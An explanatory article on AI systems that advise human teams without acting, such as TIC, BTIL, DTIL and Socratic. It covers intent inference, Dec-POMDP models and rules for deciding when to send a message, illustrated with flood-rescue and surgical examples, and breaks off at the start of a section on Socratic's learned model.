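# AI that advises human teams instead of acting for them: how the systems work and where they fail

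## What an AI adviser to a human team does

An AI adviser to a human team is a computer system that watches people carry out a task together and sends them messages, but does none of the task itself. Its usual job is to catch a misunderstanding before it sets the team back much. For example, suppose a police officer and a firefighter set out in separate vehicles to rescue people after a flood. They had no time to agree on a plan, and they can't talk on the road. The largest group of stranded people is at a mall, cut off by two broken bridges. Repairing either bridge opens the way, but each repair takes both vehicles. The officer heads for one bridge and the firefighter for the other. Neither can see the other, so each will arrive and wait for a partner who is not coming. An adviser that can see the whole map could spot this several moves ahead, and one short message would prevent it.

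Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, used this scene to develop TIC, an adviser that learns from a team's past behaviour. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, later had human players do the same task. The players had 30 time steps to reach one victim at City Hall, two at a campsite and four at the mall. Either vehicle can clear City Hall or the campsite on its own.

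### Advisers, teammates and reviews after the event

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, distinguish actions that change the world from messages that change only what the receiver believes, though they acknowledge that the distinction is sometimes unclear in practice. An adviser can only send messages, whereas an AI teammate can also act. A robot fire engine that drives to a bridge is therefore a teammate, however many messages it sends. In a 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, Zhang built a teammate, EPike, which works alongside others on the task, and an adviser, TARS, which monitors a team and intervenes when it needs help. According to MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration*, a typical TARS message to rescuers would be that a colleague has already gone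 to a certain room.

The terms "coach" and "teammate" don't reliably show whether an AI system only advises. *Socratic* calls its adviser a coach, but *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same word for a system that blends an expert's controls with those of a person learning to race drones. That system aims to make the learner independent, yet its commands move the drone. "Teammate" is also used loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five quite different types of team, and they criticize the usual definitions for not specifying when a tool becomes a teammate. The psychological taxonomy they borrow lists advising, meaning expert help from someone with no authority over the person helped, as one kind of work a team member can do, so by that taxonomy an adviser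 might well belong to the team. It is easier to check whether a system acts in the task than whether it counts as a teammate.

An AI adviser differs in timing from the tools that teams already use to examine their own work, such as debriefings and questionnaires. A documented case from heart surgery shows why timing matters. Once the patient is off the heart-lung machine, the anaesthetist gives protamine to reverse the blood thinner heparin. Protamine has to go in over five to ten minutes because some patients react to it dangerously. Heparin always goes in all at once, and in this case a trainee gave protamine the same way. A sterile drape stands between the trainee and the surgeon, so the surgeon will not know about such an error unless somebody mentions it.

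Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, simulated 300 of these procedures. In 155 of them the trainee had the wrong method in mind. Given the full record of an operation, their program identified the misunderstanding every time, but this was easy because the record includes the dose, and it comes too late to help the patient. When they ran the program at the moment the surgeon asks for protamine, it had to rely on indirect signs, such as how often the trainee spoke up (the simulation made well-informed trainees talk more), and it caught 119 of the 155. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies false alarms in about 65 of the 145 procedures where nothing was wrong. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. That may be true, but a surgical team that hears a false warning in nearly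 half of the operations where nothing is wrong may start to ignore the warnings.

One reason to build an adviser, rather than a better teammate or training course, is that some teams have nobody to watch the whole task and coach them as they work. Sports teams have coaches who can see the whole field, but hospitals cannot spare specialists to observe operations, and the instructors who coach flight crews in simulators cannot ride along on every flight. The *Socratic* paper adds that an adviser can help where an AI system cannot act but can still analyse what people are doing. For example, software that cannot repair a bridge may still notice that two people who should be meeting at the same bridge are driving to different ones. This argument assumes that the software can see the whole task. A simulation provides that view automatically, but in an operating room somebody has to install sensors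 and get them working.

### Shared mental models

The flood team and the surgical team both lack a shared mental model. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a situation a mental model, and the part that team members have in common is their shared mental model. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* lists what it can cover: the equipment, the task, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and how the members depend on one another. The two rescuers agree about the task, since both know that a bridge takes two people, but they differ about what the other person is going to do.

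Even experienced professionals differ in this way. For *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members* (2016), Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues recruited 20 six-person surgical teams from two hospitals in Auckland. Before each of two simulated emergency operations, the surgeons, anaesthetic staff and nurses sat at separate computers, put 20 task cards in order and marked which of the three groups was primarily responsible for each task. They largely agreed on the order, with an average similarity of 87%. Average similarity on responsibility was 70%, and only 51% for half of the tasks. They agreed least about who should check that the patient lay correctly on the table, which each group claimed as its own job. Two members of a team agreed on that task 38 or 39% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the three groups at random.

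The Auckland study measured disagreement, not the harm that follows from it. *Conditioning team cognition*, a meta-analysis of 107 studies by Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), found a correlation of 0.35 between how well teams share and organise knowledge and how well they perform. This is a moderate correlation, accounting for about 12% of the variation in performance, and it cannot show which of the two influences the other. Niler and colleagues also suggest why dispersed teams should depend more on common understanding. People who work side by side notice and correct each other's mistakes, which the rescuers cannot do from their separate roads.

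Teammates can be "on the same page" while having different intents, that is, while pursuing different sub-tasks at the same moment. If the officer goes to City Hall while the firefighter goes to the campsite, their intents differ and the team is doing well. The 2021 surgical program reported a problem whenever its estimates for two people differed, which suits a question like how to give a drug. By the time of his doctoral summary, *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork*, Seo (2024) had adopted a looser definition, under which coordination fails when intents are incompatible. An adviser that uses this definition needs a way to tell good combinations of intents from bad ones.

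### Four questions for any adviser

An adviser's design comes down to four questions: what it observes, what it infers, when it sends a message, and what the message contains.

In the flood, TIC's adviser observes the positions of both vehicles and the state of both bridges, which is more than either rescuer can see, but it has to infer the rescuers' destinations from how they drive. Among other designs, TARS infers what each team member believes about the others' plans, and ProToM, which advises people with separate goals, infers what each person is ultimately trying to achieve.

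After one move, the adviser has little evidence about anyone's destination, and by the time it has excellent evidence, after ten moves, it is too late to help. Messages also interrupt people. TIC therefore weighs the expected gain from an intervention against a penalty for intervening, while TARS waits until the risk of failure passes a set limit. The adviser might recommend an intent ("go to the north bridge"), report a fact ("the firefighter is at the south bridge") or propose an action and give the reason. Reporting a fact leaves the decision with the officer. A recommendation is quicker to follow, but its quality depends on the adviser's inference.

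### The task as a mathematical model

To calculate whether a message is worth sending, the adviser needs a formal description of the task. TIC and Socratic use a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each member chooses their own actions, and "partially observable" that each sees only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions, not on how the team got there. The model is a tuple, an ordered list of nine parts:

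(*n*, *S*, *A*, Ω, *T*, *O*, *R*, γ, *h*)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the flood rescue |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of team members | 2, the officer and the firefighter |
| *S* | the possible states of the task | where both vehicles are, which bridges still need repair, who is still waiting |
| *A* | the joint actions, one choice per member | each member moves, stays put or carries out a rescue |
| Ω | the joint observations | what each can see from the road, which includes the other vehicle only nearby or at a landmark |
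| *T* | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | a repair succeeds if both are at the bridge and fails if one is there alone |
| *O* | the probability of each joint observation, given the new state and the joint action | how likely the officer is to see the fire engine from where the last move ended |
| *R* | the shared reward, one score for the whole team | the number of people rescued |
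| γ | the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count | below 1, an early rescue counts for more than a late one |
| *h* | the horizon, or length of the task | 30 time steps |

The adviser is not one of the *n* members and has no actions in *A*. In TIC and Socratic, it sees the state *S* directly, as a sports coach sees the pitch.

In principle, a computer could solve this model for the best possible joint behaviour and give each rescuer a set of instructions before they leave. One obstacle is the amount of computation. Pynadath and Tambe show that planning optimally for a team that cannot communicate is, in general, NEXP-complete, which means the worst cases need at least exponential time. If members can exchange messages freely, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but needs only a manageable amount of memory. This result concerns messages among the members,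 not from an outside adviser, but it suggests how much a little communication can help. The other obstacle is that people will make mistakes when carrying out a long list of instructions.

An adviser also needs a description of what the members are likely to do, which the tuple doesn't include. TIC and Socratic add a team model that specifies, for each member, the probability of each action given the state and the member's intent, and the probability that the intent changes from one step to the next.

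### Three ways to learn from what people do

Such descriptions come from watching behaviour, which three methods with confusingly similar names use in different ways. Suppose the officer drives east from a crossroads, keeps going east at the turning for the campsite, then stops at the south bridge and waits. The pairs of state and action are (crossroads, east), (campsite turning, east) and (south bridge, stay).

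Imitation learning takes such records, usually from many past runs, and returns a policy, which describes what this person tends to do in each situation. It might find that the officer drives past the campsite turning eight times out of ten. It doesn't require an explanation for the behavior, and it copies both good and bad habits. TIC can still evaluate those habits because its designers supply the shared reward, *R*, separately. It uses the learned policy to predict where the team will end up and *R* to value that outcome.

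Inverse reinforcement learning starts from similar records but infers a reward, assuming that people act more or less to maximize it. From the officer's drive, it might infer that he values opening the road to the mall more than rescuing the two people at the campsite. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies this method to a simulated kitchen with three chefs, one rewarded for cooking, one for delivering and one for both. Its algorithms try to infer each chef's reward from 1,000 recorded trajectories.

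Inverse planning works on the single run in progress. It takes as given a list of possible goals and a planner that predicts how a person with each goal would act, and it returns a probability for every goal on the list. Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProToM*, use the standard update, in which *g* is a goal, *a* the latest action and *b* what the person believes about the situation:

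new P(*g*) ∝ old P(*g*) × P(*a* | *g*, *b*)

Suppose the officer could be heading for the campsite, the north bridge or the south bridge, and each starts with a probability of one third. The method is estimating an intent here, because these are destinations of the moment. Driving east from the crossroads has a probability of 0.8 for someone going to the campsite or the south bridge, and 0.1 for someone going to the north bridge. After that move, the estimates are 47% for the campsite, 6% for the north bridge and 47% for the south bridge. Passing the campsite turning has a probability of 0.1 for someone going to the campsite, 0.1 for the north bridge and 0.9 for the south bridge. The estimates become 10%, 1% and 89% before the officer has reached the bridge.

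The methods overlap in use, which may be why people mix up the labels. Like inverse planning, TIC applies Bayes' rule during the task to estimate intents, but it gets its action probabilities from recorded behaviour rather than from a planner. Bortoletto and colleagues describe TIC as inverse reinforcement learning, but the method described in TIC's own paper is imitation learning, with the reward as an input.

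### A shared goal and a fixed set of plans

Most of these advisers rest on two assumptions, and both appear in the flood model. The first is that the team has a single goal. *R* is one number for everybody, and Pynadath and Tambe even define a team as people with a common goal and no private ones. If the officer has orders to evacuate City Hall first, whatever happens elsewhere, a message that raises the total number of rescues may be bad advice for the officer. ProToM does not make this assumption.

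The other is that somebody wrote down the possible plans in advance. TIC needs a finite list of intents, and TARS needs a plan and a set of beliefs that members might hold about it. If the firefighter finds a boat and sets off across the water, no intent on the list fits, and the adviser will misclassify the trip as a drive to a bridge. Seo concedes that a complete list of intents is often unrealistic, and suggests that an adviser without one could recommend the best action at that moment.

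## TIC: learning how a team behaves and recommending an intent

TIC, short for Task-time Interventions for Improving Collaboration, needs a description of how each team member behaves. The surgical program of 2021 used one that its designers wrote by hand. By 2023, Sangwon Seo, Vaibhav Unhelkar and their colleagues at Rice University had ways to learn the description from recordings of a team and to decide whether a disagreement is harmful enough to justify a message.

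### The 2021 AI Coach

Seo and colleagues called the surgical program an AI Coach. It represents each member's understanding of the task as a hidden variable, *x*. For the trainee who is about to give protamine, *x* is either "all at once" or "gradually". The designers supply a policy for each member, π(*a* | *s*, *x*), which is the probability of action *a* in state *s* for somebody with understanding *x*. The program multiplies these probabilities over all the steps it has observed:

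P(*x* | record) ∝ P(*x*) × π(*a*₀ | *s*₀, *x*) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *x*) × …

It then picks the likeliest *x* for each member and reports a problem if two members differ.

Besides the protamine procedure, Seo and colleagues simulated a misunderstanding between two nurses. A scrub nurse, who has to stay in the sterile area around the operating table, asks a circulating nurse to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The sutures are in a cabinet in the same room, and the scalpels are in a storage area next door. The program can detect the request but not which item the scrub nurse named, so it has to infer both what the scrub nurse wants and what the circulating nurse has understood. If a scalpel has just fallen off the sterile field, for example, the request is more likely to be for a scalpel. The circulating nurse's first few steps also suggest which item that nurse is going to fetch.

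The program caught 75.9% of the misunderstandings when given two steps before the request and five after it, and 98.5% when given the full record of about 30 steps. Neither figure reflects false alarms, which were the program's weakness in the protamine simulation.

Both tests favoured the program because it used the same policies that had generated the behaviour, and a real anaesthetist's policy can't be looked up. The program also assumed that a person's understanding stays the same throughout the task, but a rescuer who has just cleared City Hall has to choose somewhere else to go.

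### BTIL: learning the team model from recordings

Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, removed both restrictions. Their algorithm, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner or BTIL, learns a policy π(*a* | *s*, *x*) for each member, where *x* is now an intent that can change during the task. It also learns each member's intent dynamics:

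T(*x*′ | *s*, *x*, *a*, *s*′)

The intent dynamics give the probability that the member's next intent is *x*′, given the present intent *x*, the state *s*, the actions *a* that the whole team took and the state *s*′ that followed. For example, the policy might show that an officer heading for bridge 1 usually turns east at the crossroads, while the intent dynamics might show that an officer who finds nobody at bridge 1 gives up on it one time in ten.

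BTIL learns from recorded runs of the task. Positions and actions are fairly easy to record, but recording intents requires someone to keep asking people what they are trying to do. BTIL therefore works with intent labels for only some of the runs, which makes it semi-supervised.

The runs don't have to show good teamwork. If the officer drives to bridge 1 while the firefighter drives to bridge 2, the run is a poor example of a rescue, but it still shows how an officer behaves when heading for bridge 1. Many earlier methods for imitating several agents at once assume either that the recorded teams performed well or that they had reached an equilibrium, in which no member could do better by changing only their own behaviour. A team with misaligned intents satisfies neither assumption.

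If every run has labels, BTIL learns mostly by counting how often the person took each action in each state with each intent. It combines the counts with a prior (a Dirichlet distribution) that acts like a few imaginary observations. Suppose there are six possible actions and the prior adds one imaginary observation of each. If an officer heading for bridge 1 passed the crossroads ten times and went east on eight of them, the estimate for going east is (8 + 1) / (10 + 6), or 56%. If the officer went east 80 times out of 100, it would be 76%. The prior matters most where there is little data, which is the case for most combinations of state and intent in a task with hundreds of thousands of them.

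Missing labels create a circular problem. To work out the intents, BTIL needs the policies, and to work out the policies, it needs the intents. An exact solution would take too much computation, so BTIL uses mean-field variational inference. This method replaces the exact probability distribution with a simpler one that treats the policies, the intent dynamics and the missing labels as independent of one another, and then adjusts the simpler distribution to fit as closely as it can. In practice, BTIL alternates between two steps:

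1. Using its current policies and dynamics, it calculates the probability of each intent at every unlabelled moment. It makes one pass forward through the recording to gather evidence from before that moment, and one pass backward to gather evidence from after it.
2. It counts again, this time in fractions. If the officer was 70% likely to be heading for bridge 1 when turning east, that turn adds 0.7 to the count for bridge 1 and 0.3 to the count for bridge 2.

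It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. The labelled runs speed this up and also provide names for the intents, which an adviser needs to recommend them. Without labels, an algorithm might find that officers have two distinct ways of driving, but it could not identify one of them as "going to bridge 1".

Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on two games in which a pair clears objects from a 7 × 7 grid. In Movers, each box is so heavy that both players have to lift it. In Cleanup, one person can carry each bag, so the players should go for different ones. With artificial players, 20 labelled runs were enough to learn policies closer to the true ones than random guesses, and another 180 unlabelled runs helped further. The error, measured as a distance that is 0 for identical policies, fell from about 0.20 to about 0.05 in Cleanup and from 0.07 to 0.04 in Movers. But in Movers the extra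 runs barely helped BTIL identify intents. It was wrong at 31 to 35% of time steps before and 30 to 33% after.

They also recorded 33 people playing alongside an AI partner. To label each player's intent, they had players select a destination in the game and let them pick up only the box they had selected. This made the labels trustworthy, but it also forced players to have one definite intent at every moment, and people's intents may usually be less clear-cut. The table shows how often BTIL assigned the wrong intent in runs it had not been trained on.

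| Share of training data with labels | Movers | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| Random policy, for comparison | 72% | 77% |

With only a fifth of the labels, results were six percentage points worse in Movers and twelve points worse in Cleanup. If asking people about their intents is expensive, using fewer labels seems worthwhile, at least in Movers.

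### Following intents during the task

TIC learns its team model with BTIL, which assumes that every member can see the whole state. The flood rescuers can't, and what the officer does next depends on everything the officer has seen so far. Learning policies that depend on a person's whole history is an unsolved problem, so Seo and colleagues model the officer from the adviser's point of view instead. The adviser sees the true state and learns how officers with a given intent tend to act in it. This loses information about what each officer has seen. The model gives the same action probabilities to two officers in the same state with the same intent, even though one may have just seen the fire engine at bridge 2 and may behave differently as a result.

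TIC also speeds up learning by handling each member's intents separately. For a team of three with four possible intents each, this cuts the calculation for one time step of a recording from roughly 4⁶ = 4,096 operations to 3 × 4² = 48.

Once the task is under way, there is no later evidence to draw on, so TIC makes only the forward pass. This is called a filter. At each step it updates the probability *F* that the member's intent is *j*:

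*F*ₜ(*j*) ∝ Σₖ *F*ₜ₋₁(*k*) × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *k*) × T(*j* | *k*, *a*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

Here *k* runs over the intents the member might have had a moment ago. The filter multiplies the old probability of each one by how well that intent explains the latest action, and then allows for the chance that the member has since switched from *k* to *j*.

Suppose the officer is equally likely to be heading for bridge 1 or bridge 2. A move east has a probability of 0.8 for an officer going to bridge 1 and 0.2 for one going to bridge 2. If the officer never changes intent, the probability of bridge 1 after one move east is

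(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

and after a second move east it is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

If the officer has a 10% chance of switching bridges after each move, these figures fall to 0.74 and 0.84. Allowing for switches makes the filter's estimates approach certainty more slowly but respond faster when someone does switch.

### Valuing a combination of intents

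Teammates with different intents are not necessarily in trouble, so TIC has to judge which combinations of intents are good in the present state. An expert could list them, but there are far too many states to do this by hand. TIC instead estimates how much reward the team will collect if it carries on from the present state *s* with the intents *x*:

V(*s*, *x*) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ *R*ₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | *s*ₜ = *s*, *x*ₜ = *x* ]

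In this formula, *x* stands for the intents of all the members together. V is the average total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, that the team would earn if it started in state *s* with those intents and everyone acted and changed intents according to the learned model until the task ended.

V therefore measures what this team is likely to achieve, which may differ from what a perfect team would achieve. If firefighters in the recordings often take a wrong turn on the way to bridge 1, V may be higher for bridge 2, even though bridge 1 would be the better choice for a team that never got lost. The imagined futures include changes of intent, so V also reflects the fact that people sometimes sort out a misunderstanding by themselves.

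TIC becomes hard to compute for larger teams because it has to calculate V for every combination of state and intents, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people. If each person has four possible intents, a team of two has 16 joint intents and a team of five has 1,024, and TIC needs a value for each of them in every state. Seo and colleagues suggest sampling possible futures or merging similar states, but as of 2023 they had tested teams of no more than three.

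### Deciding when to send a message

TIC's objective is the team's total reward minus a cost, *c*, for every message. Finding the best possible messaging policy is computationally intractable, so TIC uses rules of thumb. The main one starts from the regret, which is the gap between the best combination of intents and the one the team seems to have:

regret = max V(*s*, *x*′) − V(*s*, *x*)

TIC sends a message if the regret minus the cost *c*, which represents the harm done by interrupting people, exceeds a threshold, δ. The message recommends the combination with the highest V. Designers can raise δ to make TIC send fewer messages, for example if they don't fully trust its estimates, or lower it to make TIC send more.

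Suppose the officer has made two moves east, towards bridge 1, and the firefighter has made two moves west, towards bridge 2. The filter gives each of these destinations a probability of 0.94. Let V be 6 if both go to bridge 1, 5 if both go to bridge 2, and 3 if they go to different bridges. Let *c* and δ both be 1.

| Officer's intent | Firefighter's intent | Probability | V | Regret | Regret − *c* | Message? |
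|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge 1 | bridge 2 | 88.6% | 3 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| bridge 1 | bridge 1 | 5.5% | 6 | 0 | −1 | no |
| bridge 2 | bridge 2 | 5.5% | 5 | 1 | 0 | no |
| bridge 2 | bridge 1 | 0.3% | 3 | 3 | 2 | yes |

In the most likely combination, the rescuers are going to different bridges, so TIC recommends bridge 1 to both. Only the firefighter has to turn round. If both had been heading for bridge 2, TIC would have sent no message, because bridge 1 is only slightly better and the improvement would barely make up for the interruption.

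Seo and colleagues call this the value-based strategy and compare it with several others. The rule-based strategy uses an expert's list of acceptable combinations and sends a message whenever the team's most likely combination is not on it. If the list contains "both at bridge 1" and "both at bridge 2", it gives the same answer as the value-based strategy in this example. But it doesn't account for the stakes, so it sends a message for a trivial mismatch as readily as for a disastrous one.

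Both of these strategies act on the most likely combination of intents as if it were certain. The confidence-based strategy also requires the probability of that combination to be above a second threshold, θ. If θ is 0.9, the 88.6% in the table is slightly too low, so the adviser waits. One more move by each rescuer in the same direction raises the probability to 97%, and the adviser sends the message one step later than it would have without the second threshold.

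The expectation-based strategy adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that call for a message and sends one if the total is more than half. In the table the total is 88.9%, but it was already 68% after a single move each, so this strategy would have sent a message then. It can differ from the value-based strategy when no combination has a probability above half. If the most likely combination has a probability of 40% and calls for a message, but none of the others do, the value-based strategy would send a message and the expectation-based strategy would not.

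The expectation-based strategy averages yes-or-no decisions instead of regrets. A 40% chance of leaving four people at the mall therefore counts for no more than a 40% chance of a short delay, as long as both regrets are over the threshold. For rescue work, averaging the regrets themselves seems more natural.

None of these strategies compares sending a message now with sending it a moment later, when the evidence will be better but there will be less time to act on it. The threshold θ is a crude substitute for that comparison. The regret equals the gain only if everybody follows the advice. If the firefighter follows it nine times out of ten, and otherwise carries on to bridge 2, the expected gain in the example is 2.7 rather than 3. This doesn't change the decision here, but it could in a closer case.

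### After the advice

A message changes people's intents, so the filter has to take it into account. The recordings can't show how, because, as Seo points out, intents in those runs changed without any advice. TIC therefore assumes that each person accepts a recommendation with a fixed compliance probability, *p*ₐ. At the moment of the message, the new estimate is a mixture:

new *F*(*x*) = (1 − *p*ₐ) × old *F*(*x*) + *p*ₐ × [1 if *x* is the recommended intent, otherwise 0]

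Before the message, the adviser put the probability that the firefighter was heading for bridge 1 at 6%. With *p*ₐ = 0.9, the message raises that to 91%. The most likely combination is now "both at bridge 1", which has no regret, so the adviser sends no further message. If the firefighter ignores the message and keeps driving west, the estimate falls to 71% after one move and 38% after two (again leaving out spontaneous changes of intent). The most likely combination is then a mismatch again, and the adviser would send another message.

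This works only if *p*ₐ is below 1. If it equals 1, the filter assigns zero probability to the firefighter going to bridge 2, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. The adviser could then detect a refusal only if its learned intent dynamics allowed a later switch back to bridge 2.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

Seo and colleagues tested TIC on Flood and three other tasks. In all of them, members can see only part of the situation.

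| Task | Team size | What the team has to coordinate | Number of states | Accuracy in inferring intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 2 | each box takes both people | about 40,000 | over 80% |
| Flood | 2 | a bridge takes both people, other sites take one | about 16,000 | over 80% |
| Cleanup | 2 | one person can carry each bag | about 135,000 | about 60% |
| Blackout | 3 | city hall and the mall take at least two people, the campsite takes one | about 74,000 | about 60% |

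Seo and colleagues generated 500 runs of each task for TIC to learn from and another 100 to test how well it inferred intents. They attribute the lower accuracy in Cleanup and Blackout to a lack of data. Cleanup has many more states, and a typical run of Blackout lasts only about 15 steps, compared with about 95 in Movers, so 500 runs provide roughly 7,500 steps of Blackout and 47,500 of Movers.

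To test the advice itself, the researchers used a team model trained on all 500 runs, with intent labels for 30% of them. They compared TIC with giving no advice and with a central controller that told every member what to do at every step, regardless of the burden of so many instructions. They ran each strategy 100 times on each task where they used it.

In Movers and Cleanup, where the reward depends on how quickly the team finishes, the researchers set the penalty for each message at one time step. In Flood and Blackout, the reward is the number of people rescued. They saw no sensible way to express an interruption as a fraction of a life, so they set the penalty to zero and reported the number of messages separately.

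As expected, the central controller collected the most reward, but it did badly once its messages were penalized. Teams without advice incurred no penalty but collected less. With a suitable δ, TIC improved on unadvised teams in all four tasks while sending relatively few messages, even in Cleanup and Blackout, where it inferred about four intents in ten incorrectly. An error matters only if it changes whether TIC sends a message. For example, if TIC infers the wrong bag for a player in Cleanup, the error does no harm as long as the player's partner is heading for neither that bag nor the correct one.

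Seo and colleagues tried the rule-based strategy only in Movers, where the compatible combinations are easy to write down. The value-based strategy matched or beat it there. This is the best evidence that V can replace an expert's judgement, although it comes from one simple task.

No strategy performed best in every case, and performance didn't rise or fall steadily with δ or θ, so the results don't support a general rule such as "be cautious". Seo and colleagues recommend recording the real team first, learning a model of it, and testing the strategies and thresholds on simulated copies of the team. This is practical, but an error in the learned model can then lead designers to choose the wrong threshold and also cause the adviser to misread people.

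The results also depend heavily on how the artificial teammates behaved. In Movers, a player who is near a box and sees no partner there changes target with a probability of 0.1 per step, so a player whose partner has gone elsewhere waits about ten steps on average. In Flood, a rescuer who sees a teammate at a bridge goes to help with the same probability. Because these teammates adapt so slowly, advice can improve their performance a lot. Real people might realize sooner that their partner has gone elsewhere, and the same messages would then help less.

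The artificial teammates also adopted every recommended intent at once, so Seo and colleagues set *p*ₐ to 1. The simulations therefore show that TIC's recommendations are good for a team that follows them, but they didn't test whether a team would. Two years later, Seo and colleagues built Socratic on the value-based strategy, lowered *p*ₐ to 0.9, and tested the system with people.

### How far "inverse reinforcement learning" fits

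TIC infers intents rather than rewards because its designers supply the shared reward. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) instead uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer each team member's reward function.

Still, Bortoletto and colleagues have some reason to apply the label to TIC. An intent such as "repair bridge 1" works rather like a small private reward for repairing bridge 1. Seo and colleagues created their artificial rescuers by assigning a reward to each intent and calculating the policy that served it. But TIC only learns what people with each intent do and never recovers those rewards.

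The distinction matters when team members want different things. TIC can learn that the officer keeps going to City Hall, but it still scores that choice using the reward it started with.

### DTIL: a successor to BTIL

BTIL stores a separate set of probabilities for every combination of state and intent, so it can't handle very large tasks or positions that vary continuously. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) replaced these tables of probabilities with neural networks in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*. Their algorithm, the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), also learns policies that depend on what each member can see, so it doesn't need TIC's approximation from the adviser's point of view.

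The other change addresses errors that build up. BTIL learns only from the recordings. If a simulated player makes one unusual move, it may land in a situation that the recordings don't contain, where it hasn't learned what to do and makes more mistakes. DTIL lets its simulated players practise the task during training. It compares how often they and the recorded players end up in each combination of observation, action and sub-task, and adjusts the networks to bring the two frequencies closer together. As in BTIL, it alternates this with guessing the unlabelled intents.

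Seo and Unhelkar compared the two algorithms on Movers and Flood, using 50 training runs by artificial players. The accuracy figures cover both members of each team and come from models that had intent labels for 20% of the data.

| | BTIL | DTIL with 20% of labels | The recorded players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in Movers | −150 | −99 | −99 |
| Average score in Flood | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
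| Intents inferred correctly in Movers | 90–91% | 78% | |
| Intents inferred correctly in Flood | 53–62% | 57–61% | |

DTIL was far better at playing the games. Its simulated teams matched the recorded ones, whereas BTIL's teams scored −150 in Movers because they never finished within the time limit. But BTIL was better at inferring intents in Movers, and about as good in Flood.

An adviser like TIC has to infer intents for its filter and predict how the rest of the task will go to calculate V. If a model's simulated teams fail whatever their intents are, V will be low for every combination and the adviser will have no basis for preferring one to another. TIC's results suggest that BTIL's predictions were good enough after 500 runs. With only 50 runs, DTIL may be better for calculating V, even if BTIL is still better at inferring people's current intents.

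On larger tasks, Seo and Unhelkar could not run BTIL. In five-against-five battles from SMACv2, a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, DTIL's teams won 47% of the time, compared with 55 to 60% for the teams they had learned from. A simpler method that learns no sub-tasks won just as often, though with slightly lower scores. Since learning sub-tasks did not make the imitators win more often, the main reason to learn them is that an adviser can use them to work out what people are doing.

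The label "inverse reinforcement learning" fits DTIL better than TIC. DTIL uses IQ-Learn, an existing algorithm that learns a function for scoring each action in each situation, and Seo and Unhelkar note that such a function can be interpreted as a reward. An adviser built on DTIL would still need a shared reward that defines which outcomes are good for the team.

DTIL's practice sessions require a simulator of the task, which is easy to provide for a game but much harder for an operating room. BTIL can learn from recordings alone, which would be an advantage there. DTIL still needs a complete, finite list of sub-tasks before it starts. Seo and Unhelkar mention team coaching as a possible use for DTIL, but the Socratic adviser, which they presented at the same 2025 conference, used BTIL.

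## Socratic: a trial of the learned adviser with people

TIC's artificial teammates adopted every recommendation at once, without having to read a message or decide whether to trust it. In 2025, Seo and colleagues tried the method on human players with a new system called Socratic (System for Objective Coaching through Automated Task-time Interventions for Collaboration). Socratic keeps TIC's intent filter and value-based rule, and it learns its team model with BTIL. It adds a way to collect intent labels from players and a screen that pauses the game to deliver advice. It also uses a compliance probability of 0.9 instead of 1, since people can ignore its advice.

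### Two games with a robot partner

Participants played Movers and Flood in a web browser, each with a programmed robot as their only teammate. In Movers, the player (Alice) and the robot (Rob) have 150 time steps to carry three boxes to a truck. Each box takes both of them to carry, and they can move the boxes in any order, but they must choose the same one each time. This is hard because each sees only part of the area and they can't exchange messages. The score is 150 minus the number of steps they take, so a team that finishes at step 60 scores 90, and a team that never finishes scores 0.

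Flood is the rescue task with the police car and the fire engine. There are seven people to rescue, four of them at the mall, and the score is the number rescued within 30 steps. Players have to know when to split up and when to meet at a bridge.

### Asking players where they are going

For the training study, 40 people played each game four times, producing 160 recordings per game. Seo and colleagues defined an intent as the next destination. In Movers, the possible destinations were the three boxes and the truck. In Flood, they were City Hall, the campsite and the two bridges.

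Players reported their intents by clicking on a destination, which the website marked with a flashing red circle. If five steps passed without a report, the website prompted the player for one. As in the earlier BTIL study, a player could pick up, drop or rescue only at the selected destination. After each game, the player watched a replay showing the moves and reported destinations, and could correct any destinations that were wrong. This let players fix reports they had forgotten to update, but hindsight may also make the recorded intents look more consistent than they were. A player who headed towards one bridge before choosing the other might remember having meant to take the second one all along.

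Seo and colleagues gave BTIL only 30% of the labels, so it had 48 fully labelled games and 112 without labels. They kept the other labels for checking. TIC's simulations had used 500 runs, also with 30% of the labels.

In this study, the adviser had to learn only how the human behaves. The designers had already computed the robot's policy with value iteration, a standard method for finding the best action in every state, and had hand-written the rules for how its intent changes. An adviser to two people would have to learn how both behave.

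### What the learned model could do

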